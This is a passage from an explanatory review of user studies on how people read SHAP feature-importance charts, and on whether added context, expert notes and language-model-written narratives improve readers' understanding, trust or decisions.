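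### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

Collaris and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a more elaborate chart helps people understand SHAP values. They compared three that SHAP's software can draw for a single prediction:

- A bar chart gives each feature a bar, pointing right if the feature raised the prediction and left if it lowered it.
- A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, so that they lead from the average prediction to the actual one.
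- A force plot lines up all the contributions along one axis, with those that raise the prediction pushing against those that lower it.

The second and third charts show that SHAP values add up, a property called additivity. The researchers expected these charts to work better than plain bars.

In the first experiment, 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree each saw two of the three charts, for two different houses. They answered nine questions about each chart. Two were about the size of contributions, such as which feature was the most important. Four were about direction, including the question that had no answer, and three were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features.

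The table converts the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model into the chance that a typical participant would answer correctly.

| Questions | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

People's scores depended more on the type of question than on the type of chart. Most people could find the longest bar, but they got about half of the other questions wrong whichever chart they had. Two unusually hard questions lowered those scores. One was the direction question that 91% answered with a rise or fall. The other asked for the smallest set of features that would take the price above a certain amount, and 52% would have been right if the set hadn't needed to be the smallest. Leaving out both questions didn't substantially change the comparison between charts.

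There was no significant overall difference between waterfall plots and bar charts, even on additivity, which waterfall plots are designed to show. Force plots did worse, mainly when people saw them first. The gap mostly disappeared among participants who had already used one of the other charts.

The researchers ran a second experiment with 279 new participants. They redrew the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom and moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right, where the other charts have them. Neither change produced a clear improvement. The force plot no longer seemed much worse than the others, but the evidence for this shift was weak. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler and work about as well. Their advice to avoid force plots has less support, since it rests mostly on the first experiment and on people's first encounter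 with the chart.

Participants also got credit for a mistake on some of the additivity questions. They had to choose features that, "if considered by the model", would put the price above a given amount. From the charts, they could answer only by adding those features' bars to the average prediction. Adding them works for a linear model with independent features, but the house-price model used boosted trees, in which features can interact.

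Adding all the SHAP bars to the average output gives the model's prediction, but adding only a few of them doesn't necessarily give what the model would predict from those features alone. In the hallway light example, the average output is 0.5. When switch A is up and switch B is down, the light is on and each switch has a SHAP value of +0.25. Adding A's bar to the average gives 0.75, but someone who knows only that A is up can't tell whether the light is on, so the expected output is still 0.5. A participant could therefore get full marks on these questions and still believe something false about SHAP.

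### From single cases to the whole model

People who see many explanations of single predictions may start to form a picture of the whole model. They have to combine the explanations in their heads, whereas the software that Okeson and colleagues studied averages the scores.

Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk of default for self-employed applicants in rural areas and 20% for everyone else. If all four combinations of job and location are equally common, the average predicted risk is 30%, and the SHAP values in percentage points are as follows.

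| Applicant | Predicted risk | SHAP, job | SHAP, location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, rural | 60% | +15 | +15 |
| Self-employed, city | 20% | +5 | −15 |
| Employed, rural | 20% | −15 | +5 |
| Employed, city | 20% | −5 | −5 |

In the city, the model predicts the same risk for self-employed and ordinarily employed people. But a careful reader who compared all four explanations could easily conclude that self-employed people always get a higher predicted risk, because self-employment has a positive score in every row where it appears and ordinary employment has a negative one. The +5 arises because self-employment raises the expected risk when the location is unknown.

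*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of people trying to generalise in this way. Participants played private lenders on a loan website where a random forest predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven features. They saw a table of 16 loan requests at a time, with values that raised the predicted risk in red and values that lowered it in blue. They could also load new requests or make up an applicant and see the prediction.

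Six participants thought aloud as they worked. They looked down the columns for rules that always held and examined exceptions more closely. One decided that credit history affected the prediction "without dependencies", then found a case that contradicted this. Another remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but missed that gender also mattered. Some assumed that a feature always changed the risk in one direction, for example that each additional dependent would have the same kind of effect, and called the model illogical when it didn't work that way.

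These participants noticed that features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much. Some also said it was hard to know when an unusual case should change their view of the model.

### Confidence before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues also measured how well people thought they understood the model. They were looking for the "illusion of explanatory depth", a term the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced in 2002. Rozenblit and Keil had found that people think they know how familiar devices work until they have to explain them.

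Forty people took part in moderated video calls, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A 1 meant knowing which features the model used, a 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and a 7 meant knowing the effect of individual values and how features interacted.

| Average rating after | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
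| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers lowered their rating between exploring the explanations and seeing their results. Writing an explanation was enough to lower the moderated group's average rating, but the crowd workers stayed confident until they saw their scores. The crowd workers also spent much less time exploring, an average of 3.8 minutes compared with 9.8 for the moderated group.

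The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall in, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the crowd workers 2.66, while guessing would give about 1.9. On average, their answers were also closer to the right range than guesses would be, so both groups had learned a little about the model.

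It isn't clear how much of the overconfidence came from the explanations. The crowd workers rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any, and exploring them raised that rating by only 0.42. Their final rating was lower than their first. Many apparently thought they understood the model just from looking at its predictions. Nobody took the test without seeing the explanations, so the study can't show whether SHAP values improved or worsened people's predictions.

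The test also required more than a rating of 4 implies. A person can know that credit history matters most, with income a distant second, and still be unable to say whether an applicant's risk is 35% or 45%. Someone whose rating dropped from 4 to 3 might have been wrong about the order of the features, or might have had the order right and been disappointed by how little it helped them predict.

A smaller study had a similar result when people could also see the whole model's behaviour. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik gave 16 people a table of loan requests and plots showing how each feature value had contributed across the dataset. Eleven felt they knew at least which features were more important than others. When all 16 predicted the model's output for six applicants, with the plots still in front of them, six people did worse than random guessing.

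### What data scientists miss

Data scientists usually know that a model can be wrong, and many use importance charts to check theirs. Their typical mistake in these studies is to accept a chart that should have made them suspicious of the model or its data.

In the best-known study, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. The 11 worked with US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can inspect the curves directly. All received a tutorial on their tool.

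The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made predictions jump for people aged exactly 38. They then asked questions that pointed towards each problem, such as how age was related to income. They also asked whether the model, trained on data from 1994, would work well on current data after adjusting for inflation, and how to improve it after looking at 20 of its mistakes.

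| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| Training data out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Hard to find improvements from a few errors | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| Two features with the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours split into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer under three names | 1 of 11 |

The third and fourth problems can directly distort an importance ranking. The filled-in ages created a false link between age and income, which could make age look more useful than it is. The duplicated feature was education, recorded once as a category and once as a number. As with the lender's two income columns, the model could rely partly on each, making education look less important. Eight of the 11 participants missed the duplication, even though the researchers had asked about both features.

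Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing something suspicious, and some did so even when the researchers had altered the explanations to make no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often.

We can't conclude from the counts that the charts caused anyone to miss a problem, because no group searched the data without them. The use of three names for federal employees is easy to overlook in any large table. Overconfidence better explains why some participants were ready to deploy the model, since they had seen a warning sign and carried on.

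### Whether expertise helps

These studies gave lay readers and data scientists different tasks, so they can't show which group reads charts better. The lay readers mostly misunderstood the model, either by taking a bar as a prediction of what changing a feature would do or by turning a few cases into a general rule. The data scientists more often failed to ask whether the model was worth explaining.

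Collaris and colleagues put the same questions to people with different levels of AI knowledge. In their combined data, people who rated their own knowledge of AI higher found the charts more informative but answered fewer questions correctly, though the effect was small. Across all participants, those who found a chart more informative tended to score higher, so feeling that they understood a chart was some indication that they did.

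In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) used interviews and a test of AI knowledge to sort 23 data scientists into 12 experts and 11 novices. Each explored data on Titanic passengers, with SHAP charts available, then answered ten questions about the model and data. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7 on average.

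With so few people, the 6.7-point difference could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 7 points. The interviews and observations show more clearly how the groups differed. The novices studied the SHAP charts closely and used them to guide their exploration, which helped them remember the details but could have led them to rely on the charts too much. The experts began with their own hypotheses and looked only at the charts that seemed relevant. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the experts' lower scores to this selective reading, which may be a reasonable way to work when people don't have to answer ten questions afterward.

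## What added context does for readers and their decisions

If people misread a ranking because something is missing from it, the obvious remedy is to supply what is missing. The lender could print a note beside each bar, or have a language model turn the whole chart into a paragraph. Researchers have tried several additions like these, but when they report that an addition helped, they may mean any of three things:

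- Liking: people find the explanation clear or satisfying, or feel more confident after reading it.
- Understanding: people answer questions about the model correctly.
- Deciding: people make better choices, such as blocking a fraudulent payment.

An improvement in readers' satisfaction, understanding or decisions doesn't guarantee an improvement in the other two. A loan applicant could enjoy reading a paragraph about their debt, wrongly conclude that the lender ignores income, and still sensibly decide to pay off a credit card.

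### Notes and examples around an insurance price

*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of added context on 80 people with no expertise in AI or insurance. Participants advised a fictional customer, Marianne, who wanted to understand the price of insuring a car she shared with her 21-year-old daughter. The researchers explained the price with SHAP values.

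The plain version of the interface had a card for each feature, with the feature's value and its effect on the price, in green if it lowered the price and red if it raised it. Other versions added context, tools for exploring the price, or both. The context consisted of

- a text above the cards about how the system sets a price, which information it uses and how to read a card
- a general note on each card, from an insurance expert, about how that feature can affect a price
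- an extra card explaining that the model doesn't use gender, although the form asks for it.

The exploration tools let people sort the cards, for example to put the features that Marianne could change at the top. They could also look up the price for other feature values. In one example, the price would fall from €187.22 to €143.91 with a Citroën Saxo.

Twenty people used each version. To measure understanding, the researchers asked them to mark 22 statements as true, false or "I don't know" while they could still see the interface. The statements covered which information the model uses, whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and whether the same feature would affect another person's price differently.

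| Version | Average number correct (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Plain cards | 14.37 |
| With context | 15.90 |
| With exploration tools | 14.32 |
| With both | 15.05 |

Averaged over the versions with and without the tools, context added about 1.1 correct answers. That difference has a standard error of about 0.6, and Bove and colleagues report that the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the gain may have come from statements that the added text answers directly. For example, anyone who read the card about gender knew that the model doesn't use gender.

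Context and exploration tools each made people significantly more satisfied, but the tools did not improve their understanding scores. This may be because the statements used to test understanding were about how the model arrived at Marianne's price, while the tools show what she would have paid with a different car. A question about her price with a Citroën might have revealed a benefit. Combining context and tools did not further increase satisfaction or understanding.

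These results come only from people who used the explanations. The researchers excluded nine of the 91 people they recruited for answering the questions without touching the interface, and real customers may do the same.

### Accurate features that look wrong

Readers may also reject a ranking that is accurate. In reviews of car products, the word "fit" predicts a negative review, although it sounds positive. Customers expect parts to fit, so they tend to mention fit when a part doesn't. In other product reviews, "problems" predicts a positive review, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had no problems.

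Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, developed a way to automatically find and explain words that look wrong as features but predict well on new data. They note that a feature can also look wrong because the model has learned an accident of its training data, and their method is not meant for those features.

The researchers trained a separate model on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories, half with one star and half with five. Each model gives every word a coefficient, so they could pick out the 200 words that counted most towards a positive review and the 200 that counted most towards a negative one.

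They then used BART, a language model, to estimate how people would expect each word to count. BART calculates the probability that a word is positive in reviews of a given kind of product. If it gave "fit" a 90% chance of being positive but the review model counted "fit" as negative, the program would mark the word as puzzling. To check this method, the researchers asked five people about each word in a sample, and BART's estimates correlated strongly with their answers.

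To supply a reason, the researchers built three tools:

- a pie chart of how many training reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- common phrases from each kind of review, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes".

One study tested different combinations of tools, including a pie chart, reviews and phrases, on 300 people in six groups. Each person saw four puzzling words, judged whether each predicted a positive or negative review, and answered questions about the tools. People who had only the pie chart could judge the words' direction correctly, but they didn't find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Reviews and phrases helped people explain why a word was predictive. Combining the pie chart with either reviews or phrases gave the best results.

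This is the clearest evidence that added context can improve both understanding and liking. Judging direction was an easy test, though, because anyone who can read a pie chart can see which slice is bigger. The explanations people gave for the words are better evidence that they learned something.

The reason also explains the training data better than it explains the model. Qu and colleagues' models treat each word separately, so "fit" counts against a review that praises "a perfect fit" as well as one that complains. A reader who has just seen "did not fit" could easily assume that the model responds to the whole phrase.

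The method may be harder to use on data other than text. Reviewers explain their opinions, so their phrases contain the reasons. If the lender's model took points off for an old car, the lender's records might show that people with old cars defaulted more often, but not why.

### What a language model has to add

A language model can write a reason for any feature, whether or not it has evidence for one. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes software that sends ChatGPT a table of SHAP values and a picture of the SHAP chart, then asks for an explanation in ordinary language. The developer can add readable feature names, feature descriptions, the model's purpose, and the reader's language and level of expertise.

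If the developer leaves out the descriptions, ChatGPT has to guess what the features are. It can work out, for example, that "MedInc" means median income. In early trials, it sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the case, so the researchers added fixed definitions of both to the instructions.

None of this information explains why a feature has the effect it does. In the researchers' example, a model predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. One patient's high level of the enzyme GGT added 0.20 to the predicted risk, and ChatGPT suggested that alcohol might be the cause, although the model has no information about drinking.

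When explaining a global bar chart, ChatGPT also wrote that high levels of another enzyme might indicate liver damage. The chart doesn't show direction, so ChatGPT must have relied on medical knowledge instead. People may have done the same when asked about BMI, and ChatGPT could be wrong about the model for the same reason.

Dwiyanti and colleagues measured only whether people felt they understood the explanations. Five laypeople and two doctors rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements such as "The explanation was clear and easy to comprehend."

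| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Chart with contextual text | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The laypeople clearly preferred the contextual text, but their average rating for it was only slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Nobody had to answer questions about the model, so a fluent but wrong explanation could have raised the ratings as much as a correct one.

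In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) argue that most generated explanations merely repeat the list of feature importances in sentences. They recommend narratives with a beginning, a middle and an end, linked by cause and effect, because research in linguistics and social science suggests that people understand these more easily.

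In the example, an applicant's requested loan of €3,632 adds 0.13 to the predicted credit risk. Being 22 years old lowers it by 0.12, renting by 0.04, and the car loan and the applicant's sex by 0.03 each. In the narrative version, the model "starts by looking at" the loan amount, and the applicant's age then lowers the predicted risk. The SHAP values contain no such sequence, because they are averages over every order of the features.

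The narrative also says that the combined factors outweigh the loan amount and "therefore" make the applicant a good risk. Together, the five contributions lower the predicted risk by 0.09 from the reference. Whether the resulting risk is low depends on the reference value, which the narrative doesn't mention.

Cedro and Martens show that standard automatic measures of text quality are of little help for judging explanations, because text that explains nothing can score as well as a real explanation. They propose seven measures of how much a text resembles a narrative. One is how much harder the text becomes for a language model to predict when its sentences are shuffled. A coherent but false story could also score well on that measure.

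### Narratives in a hospital and a bank

If a language model invents reasons because it was given none, developers can try supplying them. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Besides SHAP values, its language model receives the patient's measurements and clinical notes, related medical terms, and a prepared summary of what each feature means and which values are dangerous.

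They compared the resulting narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Quality | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Medically plausible | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Useful | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Helps to make sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Another language model gave all these scores, so they are predictions of what clinicians would like. The researchers still plan to ask clinicians. Almost none of the improvement is in faithfulness to the model. Much of it probably comes from the notes and medical knowledge, which could be useful to a doctor even without a prediction.

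Combining these sources also makes it harder to tell what the prediction depended on. One narrative mentions kidney function, low oxygen and acute respiratory failure in the same paragraph, then recommends closer monitoring and more breathing support. A doctor might reasonably agree, but SHAP values can't show that either measure would help.

Even with strict instructions, the language models added information that wasn't in their sources. A small model sometimes wrote that patients were receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when they weren't. Chandrasekaran and colleagues got more reliable results from a larger model.

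*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a bank in Singapore has used in its daily work to look for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. For each suspicious customer, a language model writes a narrative from the predicted probability and the ten features with the largest SHAP values. The model is instructed to cite only those features and not to speculate.

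The bank's analysts reported that the narratives reduced the mental effort of sorting through alerts. They could quickly judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation, and the narratives drew their attention to warning signs they didn't normally monitor. Earlier versions of the system had shown them SHAP waterfall plots, which they found slow to read.

Analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules. Alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules rose from about 129 to about 269. But the new system also replaced the rules with a machine-learning model, so these figures don't show how much the narratives contributed. The analysts had the narratives when they confirmed the alerts, so persuasive writing could also have raised the confirmation rate.

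When evaluators checked narratives for 20 alerts, the best of three language models averaged 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The most common mistakes were exaggerated SHAP values, some ten times too large, and misunderstandings of the ratio between incoming and outgoing money.

People can make the same kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues write that low transaction activity produced negative SHAP values, and they take this to mean that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule. But negative values in their chart mean lower risk, so low activity reduced the predicted risk.

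### Do narratives work as trust cues?

Neither the hospital nor the bank study compared decisions made with and without a narrative. Lukassen and colleagues made that comparison in May 2026, but their readers were language models instead of people: GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the narratives.

The narratives explained forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The researchers chose a writing method that had scored well for quality in their earlier work, then tested whether the narratives were useful. They collected 2,730 judgments across 60 test weeks and five experiments. Readers had the features and SHAP values in both conditions below, and in most of the experiments they also had figures on the model's overall accuracy.

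| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large a forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would respond to changed features | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error for a new week after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
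| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. To create unreliable forecasts, the researchers made the record of past electricity use too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. They then reran the forecasting model and generated new narratives. These accurately described the SHAP values for the altered data, but presented that data as normal.

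The narratives made the readers more likely to call any forecast reliable. This slightly improved their judgment of good forecasts but worsened their judgment of bad ones much more. If half of all forecasts were unreliable, the narratives would lower the readers' overall accuracy from 62.5% to 56.7%.

In the placebo experiment, some readers got a narrative written for a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, about as often as the other readers. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever it contains. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the increase with the placebo just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

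The other four comparisons don't prove that narratives are useless. In the first task, for example, a narrative could plausibly do anything from halving the odds of a correct answer to raising them by about half. GPT-4o is from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, so newer models might write more critical narratives or read them more carefully. The researchers suspect that narratives would sway people even more than they swayed the language models, but they haven't tested this.

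The bank's analysts may still be right that narratives save effort. A narrative that let them reach the same decision sooner would be worth having even if it didn't make them more accurate. The bank could test this by timing its analysts with and without the narratives, including on some alerts where the data are wrong.

### Choosing the more accurate model

In experiments on decisions, a placebo helps separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having something to read. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 online workers to choose the more accurate of two models that predict Airbnb prices. Each worker made ten choices and saw a bar chart of feature importances for each model. The placebo charts had random bars.

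One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right choice. Some people saw models with 19 numerical features, and others saw models with those 19 plus eight more, most of them categorical. The charts for the two kinds of linear model, ridge and lasso, showed the coefficients.

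| Explanation | Correct, 19 features | Correct, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The random bars contained no information, yet people who saw them were right 60.2% of the time with 27 features. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these people picked the model with the smaller error on the listing they were looking at, although the instructions warned against this. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten listings with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which almost exactly matches the results for people who saw random bars.

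Without the placebo, a chart with random bars, readers would see only that SHAP's 69.5% is nearly 20 percentage points better than guessing. Compared with the placebo, the gain is 9.3 points, and with 19 features it is only 3.1 points. With 27 features, the ridge charts did worse than random bars, so a real explanation isn't always better than a meaningless one. The charts had from one to 19 bars, and showing more of the ranking made no clear difference.

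A ranking also couldn't help much with this task, because it doesn't show how accurate a model is. People could only judge whether the list looked sensible for New York.

### Catching fraud

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues studied three professional fraud analysts doing their usual work. The analysts reviewed real purchases from an online shop and chose whether to approve each one, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions.

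The explanations listed six features, in green if they pointed to a legitimate purchase and in red if they pointed to fraud. One placebo highlighted random features, and the other highlighted irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

The researchers measured decisions by the revenue they cost the shop:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{\sum_{\text{blocked legitimate}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v+\sum_{\text{approved fraud}}\alpha\,v}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}}(1+\lambda)\,v}$$

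Here v is the value of a purchase. When an analyst blocks a legitimate purchase, β is the chance of losing the sale and δ is the chance of losing the customer. λ is the customer's expected future spending divided by v. The weight α reflects the cost of approving a fraud.

Suppose an analyst reviews nine legitimate purchases of $100 and one fraudulent purchase of $500. To keep the sums simple, α and β are 1 and λ is 0. Blocking one legitimate purchase loses 100/900, or 11%, while approving the fraud loses 500/900, or 56%. The analyst's accuracy is 90% with either mistake.

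| Shown with the purchase data | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Model's score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

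Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the explanations helped. The shop lost less with random features than with any of the three real methods, but the differences were small and could easily be due to chance. The analysts also took longer with an explanation than with the score alone.

Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy and the largest loss. They approved more purchases than with the score alone, so they blocked fewer honest customers but also caught less fraud. Only about 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were under any of the seven conditions.

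In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, explanations had improved accuracy. Jesus and colleagues had made half of the purchases fraudulent, didn't let analysts escalate cases and ignored the amounts of money involved. The contrast suggests that a benefit in a simplified test may disappear under realistic conditions.

The newer study had only three analysts, too few to assign different people to different conditions. The analysts worked first with the data alone, then with the score, and finally with the explanations, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

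### Eight versions of SHAP

An explanation might fail because it uses the wrong version of SHAP. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions that use different values for missing features and therefore have different references. Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about whether a case was risky. The cases came from five datasets on subjects such as credit, maternal health and card fraud.

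Participants saw the model's score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values with short notes such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

The table gives odds ratios for five of the versions, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

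| Values used for missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values that fit the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that lead to a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but three substantially raised confidence. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise a 50% chance of giving a higher confidence rating to about 61%. The version people found clearest was not one of those three.

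Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations could cause automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's output. More confidence without more accuracy is a reason to worry, but a direct test of automation bias would count how often people accept a wrong prediction with and without an explanation. They describe the increase in confidence as consistent in the abstract, but it was close to zero for some versions. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. Drawing each feature separately gave an odds ratio of 1.19 with a standard error of 0.23, which is compatible with a useful improvement or a small decline.

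The researchers also found that common automatic measures of explanation quality don't predict people's reactions. People were less confident in their decisions when explanations concentrated importance in a few features, which developers often assume makes an explanation easier to use.

### Recommendations without a test on readers

These experiments cover guidance, expert notes, example values, reasons from training data, and generated prose. Much of the other context researchers recommend has less evidence to support it.

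| Recommended context | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Naming the reference | Worked examples. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues changed the reference but used the same display for every version. |
| Rank intervals and ties | Tests on data, which show whether the intervals are correct but not whether people read them correctly |
| Several rankings side by side | Interviews with seven developers, without a score for understanding |
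| Direction of effect | Bove and colleagues and Amarasinghe and colleagues included it in every version that had an explanation, so they didn't test its effect. |
| A separate warning about unusual data | A suggestion by Lukassen and colleagues, who would show it before the narrative |

The lender could test fairly cheaply whether naming the comparison group helps applicants. One group of applicants would see the usual chart, a second would see it with a line saying that it compares them with people who just passed, and a third would see it with an irrelevant line of the same length. The lender could ask all three groups how clear the chart was, whether a missing income bar means that the model ignores income, and which change they would make before applying again.
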